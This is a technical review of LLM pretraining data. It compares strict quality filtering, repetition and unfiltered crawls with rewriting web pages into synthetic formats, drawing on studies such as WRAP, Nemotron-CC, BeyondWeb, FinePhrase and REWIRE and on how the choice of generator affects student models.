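With the usual weight decay, training for ten epochs on the same filtered text lowered the student's score by 6 points compared with training on fresh text from the same filter. Doubling the weight decay reduced the drop to less than 3 points. A developer who tested repetition only at the usual weight decay would conclude that strict filtering fails much sooner than it has to.

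Students trained on more tokens per parameter could also repeat DCLM's text more times before their scores fell to the level of one pass over RefinedWeb. Larger students trained on the same number of tokens could repeat it fewer times. With too little unique text, DCLM's strict filter did worse than RefinedWeb. Fang and colleagues also expected it to do worse if data became much scarcer than compute, because the developer could then repeat RefinedWeb a few times instead of using it once.

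A developer can repeat some pages more often than others. DCLM's dataset contains many near-copies because its makers deduplicated it in separate batches. Fang and colleagues used these copies to study individual pages, training students with 7 billion parameters on 138 billion tokens drawn from the dataset. A random sample gave an MMLU score of 42.2. Removing all the duplicates before sampling lowered it to 28.5, apparently because the pages with many copies were better. Penedo and colleagues had seen something similar when they deduplicated across all their snapshots at once. The score in Fang and colleagues' study rose to 46.0 when they used one copy of each page that ranked high on both classifier score and number of copies.

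A single quality cutoff works while there are plenty of good pages. When the team cut the supply to 280 billion tokens, duplicates included, the best method used up to five copies of the top pages and fewer of the rest. It beat a single cutoff by less than a point on the 22-test average, so the evidence is thin. The idea is sensible, though, because a strict threshold in effect means training for ten epochs on a page scoring 3.0 and none on a page scoring 2.9.

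### Training on the whole crawl

In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto at Stanford asked how low a loss anyone could reach from a given crawl with no limit on compute, using whatever model size and number of epochs worked best. They found that it was best not to filter the crawl at all.

The full crawl of 240 trillion tokens was far too large to train on, so the team applied the filters to random samples of between 670 million and 10 billion tokens. This kept the filtered and unfiltered sets in their true proportions. They tried five filters on the smallest sample. A rule against repetitive pages kept 45 percent of the tokens, a rule requiring common English words kept 50 percent, an English-language classifier kept 28 percent, RefinedWeb's full set of rules kept 13 percent, and DCLM's complete filter kept 2 percent. The models trained on this data had between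 15 million and 7 billion parameters, and the team adjusted the weight decay and length of training for each size.

The smallest student did worse when trained on the raw sample than on most of the filtered ones, and more training seemed unlikely to change that. With 330 million parameters or more, students trained on the raw sample eventually overtook those trained on each of the five filtered versions. A student with 1 billion parameters reached the lowest loss. The test text included pages from FineWeb-Edu, so a model whose training data included cookie notices, spam and foreign-language pages ended up predicting educational English better than models trained only on filtered text.

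The raw sample still did better than DCLM's filter when the team gave that filter 100 million tokens, more than RefinedWeb's share. They ran this check because the filter had left only about 14 million tokens of the sample, which may have been too few to train anything.

The amount of training needed before raw text overtakes RefinedWeb grows faster than the crawl. For a 1-billion-parameter student, raw text overtook RefinedWeb after about one epoch of the 670-million-token sample, three epochs of a 2-billion-token sample and ten epochs of the 10-billion-token sample. A sample 15 times larger therefore needed about 150 times as much training. Larger students needed fewer epochs. For an 80-million-parameter student, raw text overtook RefinedWeb on the smallest sample but never did on the largest.

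The team extrapolated these crossing points to the full 240 trillion tokens in two ways, and both gave the crossover figure mentioned earlier, about 10^30 operations. Assuming 600 training tokens per parameter implies a model with about 17 trillion parameters trained for 42 epochs, while assuming four epochs implies one with about 170 trillion parameters. For comparison, the paper cites an estimate of 5 × 10^26 operations for the largest recent pretraining run and a forecast of 10^29 by 2030. The agreement between the two projections is reassuring, but both extend the same small experiments by many orders of magnitude.

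To see why bad text does so little harm, the researchers added worse text: strings of made-up words, and real web pages with their words in random order. Both hurt the smallest model at every amount tested. But a model with 330 million parameters did better when trained on the raw sample plus twice as many tokens of shuffled pages than on the raw sample alone. A shuffled page about France still contains "Paris", and a large enough model can learn from that without getting worse at ordinary word order. The researchers' explanation is that a large model has enough parameters to handle junk separately from other text, while in a small model the two compete for the same parameters.

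Text that looks right but is wrong should be more dangerous, because no model can distinguish it from correct text. The researchers searched Common Crawl for pages relevant to MMLU questions in four subjects and had GPT-5 mini judge them. Pages that supported the correct answer outnumbered pages that contradicted it by at least ten to one. These subjects have rare, distinctive keywords, and the ratio could be much worse for medical advice or politics.

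The experiments are also limited to dense models, which use every parameter for every prediction, and include no later training stages or synthetic text. The samples contain fewer duplicates than the full crawl would. The crawl ends before 2023, so it has little of the machine-written text that has since become common on the web.

### How both results can hold

Fang and colleagues fixed the amount of training and had enough loosely filtered text to avoid repeating any, while Mohri and colleagues trained on each dataset until further training on it stopped helping. The 2023 formula shows how much this difference matters. Suppose a filter keeps a tenth of a dataset, and each token it keeps is as useful as *m* average tokens from the full dataset. The table shows how large *m* must be for the filter to help.

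| Epochs over the whole dataset | Epochs over the filtered tenth | *m* needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 10 | 1.3 |
| 4 | 40 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 100 | 4.8 |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | 10 |

Fang and colleagues tested the setting in the second row, where the kept text has to be only 1.3 times as useful as the average. A decent filter achieves that easily. In the last row, the developer can gain nothing more from either dataset, so keeping a tenth of the text is better only if that tenth is ten times as useful. The lower rows make filtering look better than it is, because the formula ignores overfitting, which would be substantial at 40 or 100 epochs.

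Both teams also found that small students trained for a long time did best with strict filters, and that large students needed them less. Many developers now train fairly small models on very large numbers of tokens because such models take less compute to run. As compute budgets grow, strict filtering therefore stays useful for longer than total compute alone would suggest. The teams started from different data, too. RefinedWeb already excludes about 87 percent of the raw crawl, so a win for DCLM's filter over RefinedWeb is little evidence of whether the basic cleaning was worthwhile.

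The last column of the table matters most for the question of compounding. A better curator might raise *m*. But if compute grows faster than the supply of web text, the *m* needed to justify a strict filter also rises, and a curator that only chooses pages has to keep improving just to stay useful. Rewriting pages instead of repeating them might avoid this problem.

### What small tests of filters can miss

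If a filter makes each token worth *m* ordinary ones, the best filter in a small test is also the best in a large run. Replacing D with mD in the scaling law changes the coefficient B but not the exponent b, so two curves that differ only in *m* never cross.

Ardalani, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *How Text Quality Interventions Reshape Neural Scaling Laws for LLMs*, found that the scaling curves for different datasets cross. They made 23 datasets from Common Crawl, 14 with filters or deduplication and nine with the help of a language model that rewrote the text. They trained over 2,000 models with between 100 million and 8 billion parameters, on 100 million to 200 billion tokens, and fitted a separate scaling law to each dataset. Both the exponents and the coefficients differed between datasets.

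Suppose one filter gives a data term of 400/D^0.30 and another gives 1,000/D^0.34, where D is the number of training tokens. At 1 billion tokens, the first filter is better, adding 0.80 to the loss compared with 0.87 for the second. The curves cross at about 9 billion tokens, and at 1 trillion the first adds 0.10 and the second 0.08. In the fitted laws, high coefficients tended to go with high exponents, so the datasets that improved fastest with scale often gave higher loss at small scales. The projected ranking changed repeatedly as compute grew, and it also depended on whether the developer was short of compute, text or parameters.

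The fitted constants are somewhat suspect. Deleting exact duplicates left 83 percent of the text, yet the estimate of the loss that no model can remove fell from 0.50 to 0.05. Removing duplicates can't have made language ten times more predictable, so the fit probably offset a change in one constant with a change in another. The same laws imply that exact deduplication reduces the compute needed a hundredfold, which needs better support. The crossings are easier to believe because Mohri and colleagues saw curves cross in models they had trained.

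FineWeb-Edu's threshold test measures the benefit of higher-quality text but not the harm of having less of it. Each test model trained on 28 billion tokens, about 2 percent of the text that passes the threshold of 3, so no text was repeated. To imitate a run of 15 trillion tokens on the filtered text, a test model would have to train on only about 2.4 billion unique tokens, repeated more than eleven times, with the weight decay adjusted for the repetition.

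A small test with repetition could still make a strict filter look worse than it would be in the real run, because repetition does more harm when a model sees fewer tokens per parameter. The test student saw about 16 tokens per parameter, while Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model saw almost 1,900. Small samples also understate duplication. Fang and colleagues found that near-copies made up 33 percent of DCLM's filtered text when they built it from a small part of the crawl, and 83 percent when they used 20 times as much of the crawl.

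Ardalani and colleagues recommend comparing filters by their fitted curves over a range of sizes instead of by their scores at one size. This is sound advice, but they needed about a hundred training runs per dataset to fit their own curves, and the largest run was still thousands of times smaller than Llama 3's.

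## Rewriting web documents into other formats

Rewriting can relieve the shortage of text that strict filtering creates. A generator can turn poor pages into text worth keeping. It can also restate good pages so that the student trains on the same facts in different words instead of on identical copies.

### How a page becomes training text

The developer chooses source documents, usually by quality score, and then writes a prompt that describes the new format. Many prompts tell the generator not to add facts. The developer also has to split long documents before rewriting them, because generators drop details from long passages. *Rephrasing the Web* (Maini, Seto and colleagues, 2024) limited each passage to 300 tokens for this reason. *Nemotron-CC* (Su, Kong and colleagues, 2024) used limits between 512 and 2,000 tokens, depending on the prompt.

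Suppose the source is this invented forum post:

> ok so we put a rain barrel behind the shed last spring, best $60 I ever spent!! It holds 180 liters. The shed roof is 6 square meters and every millimeter of rain gives you a liter per square meter, so one good 10 mm shower is 60 liters. CLICK HERE for more garden hacks

A prompt for questions and answers might produce this:

> How much water does a 6-square-meter roof collect in a 10-millimeter shower? It collects about 60 liters. How much of a 180-liter barrel would that fill? It would fill a third.

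A prompt for a table might produce this, followed by a question about it:

| Rainfall | Water from the roof | Share of the barrel |
|---|---|---|
| 1 mm | 6 liters | 3 percent |
| 10 mm | 60 liters | 33 percent |
| 30 mm | 180 liters | 100 percent |

And a prompt for a math problem might produce this:

> A roof of 6 square meters drains into a 180-liter barrel that already holds 60 liters. Each millimeter of rain puts 1 liter on each square meter. How much rain will fill the barrel? The barrel has room for 180 − 60 = 120 liters. The roof collects 6 liters per millimeter of rain, so filling the barrel takes 120 ÷ 6 = 20 millimeters.

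All three rewrites omit the price of the barrel and the writer's enthusiasm. The table and the math problem also contain numbers that aren't in the post, which is hard to avoid when the format requires a calculation.

After rewriting, Su and colleagues cleaned the results by deleting unfinished outputs, outputs under 50 tokens and stock openings such as "Here is a paraphrased version:". They did not check whether the rewrites were true or faithful to the source, and few developers could at this scale. Errors are common, and when Niklaus and colleagues audited 10,000 math problems generated by a Gemma 3 model with 1 billion parameters, only 68 percent of the equations were correct. Some pages also don't suit the format. The math prompt turned a page about the architect Paul Revere Williams into a question about who he was, with a short biography as the "solution".

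The developer should also check for benchmark leakage, meaning test questions that appear in the training text. Niklaus and colleagues counted documents that shared ten consecutive words with any of their tests. They found 735 per billion tokens in their rewrites and 841 in the source pages, so rewriting did not increase leakage by this measure. But the measure can miss leakage in rewritten text, because a paraphrased test question may give away the answer without sharing ten consecutive words with the original.

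Finally, the developer mixes the rewrites with original text. Maini and colleagues used equal amounts of each. Su and colleagues added their question-and-answer pairs to the end of the passage they came from.

### From WRAP to BeyondWeb

In a method called Web Rephrase Augmented Pre-training (WRAP), Maini and colleagues had a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters rewrite passages from C4 in four styles: words a toddler would understand, the English of Wikipedia, terse and difficult prose, and questions with answers. One of the largest models they trained, with 1.3 billion parameters, learned from 85 billion tokens of C4 along with question-and-answer rewrites of the same text. It averaged 49.4 percent on eight tests of general understanding. Another, trained on twice as much C4 without rewrites, averaged 47.3 percent. The team estimated that WRAP made pretraining about three times faster.

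Two of the eight tests, BoolQ and TruthfulQA, account for almost nine-tenths of that gain. BoolQ consists of yes-or-no questions about a passage, and its scores were erratic, with the student trained on half of C4 beating the one trained on all of it by 5 points. TruthfulQA covers common misconceptions. The researchers suggest that the generator corrected misconceptions as it rewrote, which would mean the rewrites contained some of the generator's own knowledge. They had checked for this by comparing 1,000 passages with their rewrites using an embedding model, and the meanings were close, but correcting one fact would hardly affect such a coarse measure.

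The WRAP student scored 45.5 percent on five tests of specialist knowledge. TinyLlama, a similar-sized model trained for three epochs on 1 trillion tokens, scored 45.6 percent. Maini and colleagues concluded that rewriting helps a model learn faster but can't give it new knowledge. But their tests could not have shown much new knowledge, because every student scored about 25 percent on MMLU, no better than guessing.

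Su and colleagues at NVIDIA then built Nemotron-CC, a dataset with 4.4 trillion tokens of original web text and 1.9 trillion tokens of rewrites. They first sorted the pages with three quality classifiers: DCLM's and two trained like FineWeb-Edu's, but on grades from other models. Each classifier sorted the pages into 20 ranked groups, and the team used the highest of each page's three ranks. This let in many more pages because quality classifiers disagree so much. In one snapshot, FineWeb-Edu's classifier and DCLM's agreed on only 10 percent of the pages that either of them rated highly.

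To measure how useful the 20 ranked groups of text were for training, the team continued training a partly trained 8-billion-parameter model on each group in turn, then used the benchmark scores to merge the groups into five quality levels. The team rewrote the lowest level once, with a prompt for Wikipedia-style text intended to remove noise and errors. For the best pages, it used that prompt and four others, which asked for varied questions and answers, a condensed version, a passage containing only the useful knowledge, and a list of key facts. This turned about 450 billion tokens of good pages into 1.5 trillion tokens of rewrites. The team left the middle levels unchanged for lack of time and compute.

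An 8-billion-parameter model trained on 1 trillion tokens, 73 percent of them from the best part of Nemotron-CC, scored 59.0 on MMLU, compared with 53.4 when DCLM replaced that part. Several changes produced this lead, and rewriting may have contributed only a little. In a separate test, rewriting the low-quality pages raised the average over ten benchmarks from 52.5 to 54.0 but lowered MMLU from 48.2 to 47.1. For the high-quality pages, replacing four of eight passes over the originals with training on rewrites raised the average from 55.8 to 56.7 and barely changed MMLU. However, the only rewrites in the best part of Nemotron-CC were questions and answers, which may help more with exam questions than the full set of rewrites did in these tests.

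Su and colleagues also argue that improvements can compound through a "flywheel" in which better data produces better models, which then write and grade better data. Their experiments cover one cycle, and the Mistral model that generated the text had not been trained on their dataset.

The largest claims for rewriting come from DatologyAI, which has a commercial interest in them. *Lessons from Scaling Synthetic Data for Trillion-scale Pretraining* (DatologyAI, 2025) describes BeyondWeb, part of the data curation platform the company sells. Pratyush Maini, who had led the work on WRAP, was one of the two main researchers. BeyondWeb rewrites documents in many ways, such as changing their format, making their tone more instructive or restating them more densely. The company has not released the data.

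Its students trained on 60 percent RedPajama, a lightly filtered set of web pages, and 40 percent rewrites. With 8 billion parameters and 180 billion tokens, they averaged as follows on 14 benchmarks:

| Text making up the other 40 percent | Average score |
|---|---|
| More RedPajama | 56.6 |
| WRAP-style questions and answers | 58.4 |
| Cosmopedia, textbooks and stories written by a model | 58.6 |
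| Nemotron-CC's rewrites of good pages | 61.1 |
| BeyondWeb | 63.7 |

The model trained on BeyondWeb matched the final score of the model trained on RedPajama after 23.2 billion tokens, a 7.7-fold speedup, and that of the model trained on Nemotron-CC after 66.2 billion, a 2.7-fold speedup. These speedups exclude the compute spent on rewriting. They also partly reflect filtering, because DatologyAI made BeyondWeb from carefully selected DCLM pages and the WRAP-style rewrites from ordinary RedPajama pages.

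A smaller experiment better separates the effect of BeyondWeb's undisclosed recipe from the effect of rewriting itself. Student models with 1 billion parameters trained on 10 billion tokens of good web text plus a second 10 billion that varied. They scored 45.5 when the second 10 billion repeated the good text, 49.2 when it was ordinary rewrites of that text, and 50.4 when it was BeyondWeb. The recipe therefore accounts for about a quarter of the gain over repetition, and rewriting good pages accounts for the rest.

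### Which formats help

Each of these teams tested its own prompts on its own data. Niklaus and colleagues compared the prompts under the same conditions while developing FinePhrase, Hugging Face's dataset of rewritten web text. In their standard setup, a student with 1.2 billion parameters trained on 21 billion tokens, half of them rewrites. The other half and the source pages for the rewrites both came from FineWeb pages that FineWeb-Edu's classifier had scored 4 or 5. The 1-billion-parameter Gemma model rewrote the source pages. The prompts included the one from REWIRE, an earlier project that used a much larger generator.

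The scores below are averages over 12 benchmarks in six categories. They are not percentages of correct answers, since the DCLM student scored 9.25 on HellaSwag, where random guessing would get a quarter of the questions right.

| Training text | Average score |
|---|---|
| Math problems | 15.31 |
| Tables | 14.83 |
| Varied questions and answers, from Nemotron-CC | 14.58 |
| Lists of frequently asked questions | 14.45 |
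| Tutorials | 14.30 |
| DCLM, not rewritten | 13.77 |
| Continuations of the page | 13.73 |
| REWIRE's guided rewrite | 13.72 |
| Condensed versions, from Nemotron-CC | 13.17 |
| Wikipedia style, from WRAP and Nemotron-CC | 13.14 |
| Lists of key facts, from Nemotron-CC | 13.11 |
| Summaries | 13.01 |
| The source pages, not rewritten | 11.82 |
| Useful knowledge only, from Nemotron-CC | 11.81 |

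Niklaus and colleagues compare everything with DCLM, the best of the unrewritten datasets, and conclude that most older prompts add nothing. That comparison is right for a developer choosing a dataset, but it understates how much rewriting helps. The source pages score only 11.82 on their own, and all but one of the prompts improved on that score.

Small differences in the table mean little, because scores typically varied by 0.2 to 0.5 points when the team repeated some runs with different random seeds. That is as large as the gap between the math problem and table formats. The table is also a poor guide to BeyondWeb's performance. Niklaus and colleagues attribute the continuation and summary prompts to BeyondWeb, but DatologyAI used both as simple baselines, and BeyondWeb beat them by about 4 points in DatologyAI's own tests.

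For the final dataset, the team switched to a better generator, the 1.7-billion-parameter SmolLM2, and kept the four formats it had designed: math problems, tables, frequently asked questions and tutorials. A student model trained on the table version scored 17.18.

### Whether poor pages are worth rewriting

Developers could recover much of the text their filters discard if rewriting could turn bad pages into good ones. Niklaus and colleagues tested this with pages that FineWeb-Edu's classifier had scored 0 or 1. A student trained only on those pages scored 8.83, and one trained only on good pages scored 11.82. A student trained on an equal mix of the good pages and tutorials rewritten from the bad ones scored 12.99.

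The result depends on what the rewrites replace. When DCLM made up the other half of the training data, the student scored 12.62, more than a point below a student trained on DCLM alone. The rewritten poor pages were better training text than FineWeb's best-scoring pages, at least in that mixture, but worse than DCLM's pages.

Good pages still make better rewrites. In the same setup, tutorials made from good pages scored 14.30. The difference was smaller in DatologyAI's experiment with 1-billion-parameter students, where rewrites of ordinary pages scored 48.6 and rewrites of good pages 49.2. But poor pages have more room to improve, and *Rephrasing natural text data with different languages and quality levels* reports that the gain from rewriting shrinks as the source text gets better. Su and colleagues' results fit this pattern, with gains of 1.5 points for poor pages and 0.9 for good ones.

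The approach also works in German. *From Data to Device* (2026), which built a small German model for phones, rewrote 84 billion tokens of educationally weak text as expert textbooks, children's textbooks and blog posts. A student trained only on the rewrites did about as well as students trained on pages that were better from the start.

None of these student models ran short of good text, so the experiments probably understate the value of rewritten poor pages in a long training run. In such a run, a rewritten poor page would replace the tenth copy of a good page, which is much easier to improve on than a good page the model hasn't seen.

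### How much original text to keep

Student models score higher when their training data includes some original text. When Niklaus and colleagues trained only on rewrites, scores fell from 14.30 to 12.32 for tutorials, from 14.45 to 13.12 for frequently asked questions and from 14.83 to 13.74 for tables, but by only 0.1 for math problems. They then varied the share of rewrites in steps of 10 percent, using the better generator and averaging scores over the four formats. The average rose from 15.1 with 10 percent rewrites to 16.8 with 60 percent, and stayed about the same up to 90 percent.

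Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, found a lower figure in a much larger experiment. They trained over 1,000 models, with 100 million to 3 billion parameters, on up to 200 billion tokens. The training text was unfiltered Common Crawl, part of which a Mistral model had rewritten either in clear, Wikipedia-like English or as questions and answers. The best share of rewritten text was consistently about 30 percent for the Wikipedia-like style. For questions and answers, it fell from about 50 percent in small runs toward 30 percent in larger ones.

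Niklaus and colleagues used benchmarks, many of which consist of questions about facts or passages, while Kang and colleagues measured the loss on 14 kinds of English text and a set of Wikipedia articles. A student model trained mostly on tidy explanations will predict some of those texts badly. The difference in original text can't easily explain the disagreement, since unfiltered pages ought to favor a larger share of rewrites.

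Kang and colleagues found that when a third of the training text was rewritten, models reached a given loss five to ten times faster than models trained on Common Crawl alone, provided the run was long enough. Models trained only on rewrites were no faster than those trained on raw Common Crawl, even though each rewrite is cleaner than its source. Cleaning also removes typos, slang and odd formatting, all of which appear in the text used to measure the loss. Maini and colleagues likewise found that without original text, their models became much worse at predicting several kinds of writing.

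The speedup warrants the same caution as DatologyAI's, because almost any reasonable filter would also beat unfiltered Common Crawl. Kang and colleagues did not compare rewriting with filtering.

Their scaling curves also suggest that rewrites help large models less. They fitted these curves to models with up to 2 billion parameters, checked them at 3 billion and extrapolated them to 400 billion, all at 50 billion training tokens. So far, benchmark results don't show this decline. Niklaus and colleagues found that adding table rewrites to good FineWeb pages raised the score by 4.7 points for a student with 500 million parameters and by 5.2 for one with 6.2 billion. BeyondWeb's lead over RedPajama was 6.7 points at 1 billion parameters and 7.1 at 8 billion. These students are still small, but developers do use models of these sizes.

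Text that a model writes without a source page did worse. Kang and colleagues had the generator write textbook chapters from keywords, and students trained only on these chapters had a clearly higher loss than students trained on Common Crawl. They connect this with model collapse, in which models trained repeatedly on model-written text lose rare content and variety. They saw no such damage from one round of rewriting.

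### What rewriting costs

Generating WRAP's 85 billion tokens of rewrites took about 25,000 GPU-hours, more than training a student model with 1.3 billion parameters. Maini and colleagues argued that this was still a reasonable use of compute because a developer can reuse the rewrites for many models and produce them on idle GPUs.

The compute needed for rewriting has since fallen sharply. FinePhrase's 486 billion tokens took about 14,700 GPU-hours, while REWIRE's 400 billion took about 352,000. FinePhrase produced about 30 times as many tokens per GPU-hour, mostly because its generator has 1.7 billion parameters and REWIRE's has 70 billion. The larger generator showed no advantage in Niklaus and colleagues' tests, where the REWIRE dataset scored 13.49.

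Rewriting still takes much more compute than filtering. Producing a token of FinePhrase took about 75 times as much GPU time as scoring a token of FineWeb with FineWeb-Edu's classifier. A developer would therefore filter first and rewrite only the pages that seem worth the extra compute.

### Where the gain comes from

Rewriting web pages removes clutter, fits more facts into the same number of tokens, adds variety and makes the text look more like test questions. The last change is the most troubling, because it could raise the student model's test scores without making it much better at anything else. Niklaus and colleagues call it "benchmark-format alignment" and warn against confusing it with better data.

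Training on table rewrites from the better generator raised the SQuAD score by 18.72 points over training on DCLM. In SQuAD, the model reads a passage and answers a question about it, and each table rewrite is likewise a block of information followed by a question about it. On HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense, the model trained on these rewrites scored 7.66, while the model trained on DCLM scored 9.25. Rewrites also trailed DCLM on PIQA, another common-sense test.

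SQuAD is one of 12 tests, but the gains on it were large enough to dominate the average. In the comparison of prompts, it accounted for nearly all of the lead over DCLM for Nemotron-CC's question-and-answer prompt and the FAQ prompt, about three-fifths of the lead for the math problem prompt, and about two-fifths for the table prompt.

Most of the deficit against DCLM on HellaSwag and PIQA came from the choice of pages rather than the rewriting. FineWeb's best-scoring pages were already weak on everyday common sense because the classifier had selected them for school material. A student trained on them without rewrites scored 7.51 on HellaSwag and 5.73 on PIQA. Mixing in math rewrites raised these to 7.68 and 6.11 and improved the other ten scores too. When the team mixed tutorials with DCLM instead, the student scored 8.87 and 7.28, close to the 9.25 and 7.42 from DCLM alone. Training only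 on rewrites did lower the HellaSwag score, to between 6.05 and 6.99 depending on the format.

Format also can't explain the lower loss that Kang and colleagues measured, since they measured it on ordinary text with no questions. They also compared word frequencies and found that raw Common Crawl was closer to the test text than the rewrites were. DatologyAI tested the effect of format without rewriting, by adding more real conversations, such as forum threads and customer support pages. Raising their share from about 4 percent to 50 percent improved the average score by only 0.9 points. This probably understates the effect of format, because real forum threads are much messier than generated questions and answers, but it is far below the 3.7 points that ordinary rewriting gave.

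Packing more information into the text also helps a little. DatologyAI's plain summaries scored 46.7, compared with 45.5 for repeating the original pages and 47.1 for Cosmopedia's model-written textbooks, which needed a larger generator.

Variety seems to matter more as training goes on. Maini and colleagues compared rewrites with ways of varying a text that take less compute, such as replacing words with synonyms or deleting them at random, in runs where the original text would otherwise have repeated about ten times. Rewrites worked much better, so the variation has to be meaningful. In DatologyAI's longer runs, the lead from question-and-answer rewrites leveled off while the lead from BeyondWeb's mixture of formats kept growing. The company's explanation is that a model soon learns all it can from a single format. But BeyondWeb also started from better pages, so the comparison doesn't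 isolate the effect of variety.

Copying a more capable generator cannot be the whole explanation for the student's improvement. *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026) reports an experiment in which the same Llama model with 8 billion parameters was both generator and student. Further training on repeated copies of a small set of articles improved its accuracy on questions about them by up to 3.5 percent, while training on its own rewrites of those articles improved it by 16.6 percent. A model can therefore write useful training text for itself, but the experiment stopped after one round, before the improved model had written any rewrites.

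## Choosing and training the model that rewrites

A second round of that experiment would be worth running only if the improved model produced better rewrites than the original. Researchers can test whether stronger generators write better training text without training a long series of models. They give the same pages to a weak generator and a strong one, then compare the models trained on each set of rewrites.

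### Larger generators

Niklaus and colleagues made the most thorough comparison of this kind while developing FinePhrase. Five Gemma 3 models turned good web pages into math problems, and the team trained students of four sizes on each set of rewrites. The columns give the size of the generator:

| Student | 270 million | 1 billion | 4 billion | 12 billion | 27 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
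| 500 million | 10.96 | 12.14 | 11.50 | 11.49 | 11.50 |
| 1.2 billion | 13.80 | 15.31 | 15.06 | 14.68 | 14.76 |
| 2.9 billion | 13.80 | 15.97 | 14.75 | 16.40 | 15.72 |
| 6.2 billion | 14.39 | 16.85 | 16.69 | 17.06 | 16.69 |

Moving from the smallest generator to the 1-billion-parameter one helped every student, especially the larger ones. Beyond that size there is no clear trend. The 12-billion generator was best for the two larger students, but its lead over the 1-billion one was small enough that a change of random seed could explain it. The 27-billion generator did worse than the 1-billion one for every student. The gap shrinks from 0.64 points for the smallest student to 0.16 for the largest, so a much bigger student might benefit from the 27-billion generator, but four noisy numbers are weak evidence for that.

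The averages also hide two opposite trends. For the 1.2-billion student, the GSM8K score rose with every increase in generator size, from 10.60 to 14.30, while the SQuAD score peaked at 53.81 with the 1-billion generator and fell to 42.08 with the 27-billion one. SQuAD counts for a twelfth of the average, so this fall lowers the 27-billion generator's average by about 1.0 points, but that average is only 0.55 points below the 1-billion generator's. On the other tests together, the 4-billion, 12-billion and 27-billion generators are all slightly ahead of the 1-billion generator. Niklaus and colleagues conclude that generators above 1 billion parameters bring no additional benefit. It would be safer to say that they bring a small benefit on the other tests combined, which their lower SQuAD scores cancel out in the average.

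Kang and colleagues found a similar result, which SQuAD can't explain because they measured loss instead of benchmark scores. They compared Llama 3 generators with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters by training 1-billion-parameter students on 5 billion tokens. The 8-billion generator's text was consistently better than the 3-billion one's. The 70-billion generator's questions and answers were only about as good as the 8-billion one's, and its Wikipedia-like rewrites were consistently worse.

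*Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* lists six reports in which making the rewriter larger stopped helping beyond some size, and takes this as a sign that rephrasing is a simple skill. It also describes the reverse experiment, which kept the rewriter fixed and made the student, the model trained on the rewrites, five times larger. The larger student gained more from the rewrites, even though it was closer to the rewriter in ability. This suggests that rewriting doesn't work mainly by letting a weak model copy a strong one, because the larger student should then have gained less.

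### Differences between model families

Above 1 billion parameters, the generator's model family mattered more than its size. Niklaus and colleagues tried six models with roughly 1 to 1.7 billion parameters on all four FinePhrase prompts. They also counted the distinct ten-character openings and the correct equations in 10,000 math problems from each model.

| Generator | Student's average score | Different openings | Correct equations |
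|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2 | 16.55 | 1,897 | 57.3% |
| Falcon 3 | 15.54 | 476 | 71.1% |
| Granite 3.1 | 14.87 | 1,627 | 61.8% |
| Llama 3.2 | 14.79 | 1,041 | 71.6% |
| Gemma 3 | 14.72 | 1,857 | 68.1% |
| Qwen3 | 14.49 | 40 | 78.9% |

Models trained on SmolLM2's text scored highest, by a full point, and those trained on Qwen3's scored lowest, even though SmolLM2 followed the instructions badly. Almost a quarter of its "math problems" contained no digits. In a separate sample of 1,000, only 68 percent of its texts had a complete solution, while all of Qwen3's had a clearly marked problem and solution.

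Niklaus and colleagues attribute this to template collapse, in which a generator gives nearly all its texts the same form. Of Qwen3's 10,000 texts, 7,619 began with the same ten characters, part of a heading that introduces the problem. A student model soon learns to predict such a template and gains nothing from seeing it again. SmolLM2's texts also varied more in length, from 4 to 4,000 tokens, compared with 100 to 2,600 for Qwen3's.

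Template collapse probably explains only a small part of the ranking. The correlation between rigid formatting and the student's score was just −0.29. Falcon 3 came second with fairly few distinct openings, and Gemma 3 came fifth with almost as many as SmolLM2. The first ten characters are also a crude measure of variety, because very different problems can follow the same heading.

SmolLM2's developers trained it on explicit rewriting tasks, which may matter more. About two-thirds of its lead over Falcon 3 came from SQuAD, so its advantage may also be narrower than the averages suggest. Still, the model that was best at arithmetic produced the least useful training text, which fits poorly with the idea that a generally better model writes better training data.

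### A model that learns from its own rewrites

In *Self-Improvement via Synthetic Data Augmentation*, Kotha, Schmidt and Hashimoto (2025) improved an 8-billion-parameter Llama model by 16.6 percent using its own rewrites. They then kept the same student but changed the model that wrote the rewrites. Increasing that model's size from 3 billion to 8 billion parameters added 3.8 percent to the student's performance, while going from 8 billion to 70 billion added only 1.2 percent.

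Kotha and colleagues also trained the generator on the source documents before it rewrote them. This resembles a second round of rewriting, done by a model that has already learned the material. The trained generator's text was no more useful than the original generator's. They conclude that this makes recursive self-improvement through rewriting look less feasible, since repeating the process would add nothing to the first gain.

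Even the first gain depended heavily on the subject. The team had the same Llama model rewrite anatomy textbooks and tested it on MMLU's anatomy questions. Training on the original books improved its score by at most 1.5 percent, and training on the rewrites by at most 3.0 percent. Retrieval, which finds relevant passages and shows them to the model with the question, improved it by 12.6 percent. The books contained useful information, but training on the rewrites gave only about a quarter of the improvement that retrieval did.

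Kotha and colleagues suspect that the difference arises because the first set of questions matches the text more closely. People wrote those questions about the articles that the model had rewritten, whereas the anatomy questions probably came from elsewhere. Pretraining usually resembles the anatomy case, because users rarely ask about a specific page in the training data. The 16.6 percent may therefore be a poor guide to how much a capable model could gain by rewriting its own pretraining text.

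### Rewriting that adds knowledge

Rephrasing may be too easy a task to show what a stronger model can do. REWIRE, the method introduced in *Recycling the Web* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2025), gives the generator a harder one. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model treats each web page as a rough draft. It identifies the page's purpose, plans how an expert would achieve it, and then writes an improved version, filling gaps with what it learned in training. A classifier trained much like DCLM's keeps the best tenth of the results.

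One source page was machine-made spam, with random words scattered around the phrase "insert excel into onenote". The model turned it into a guide to three ways of putting a spreadsheet into OneNote. Only the topic came from the page, so the guide could be only as accurate as the model's own knowledge.

Adding these rewrites to DCLM's text raised the average score on DCLM's 22 tests by 1.0 points for student models with 1 billion parameters, 1.3 for 3 billion and 2.5 for 7 billion. This was at least as good as doubling the supply of web pages. About 82 percent of the added documents came from pages that DCLM's filter would have discarded. Nguyen and colleagues say they used a large generator because the method relies on knowledge and reasoning, but they didn't try a smaller one.

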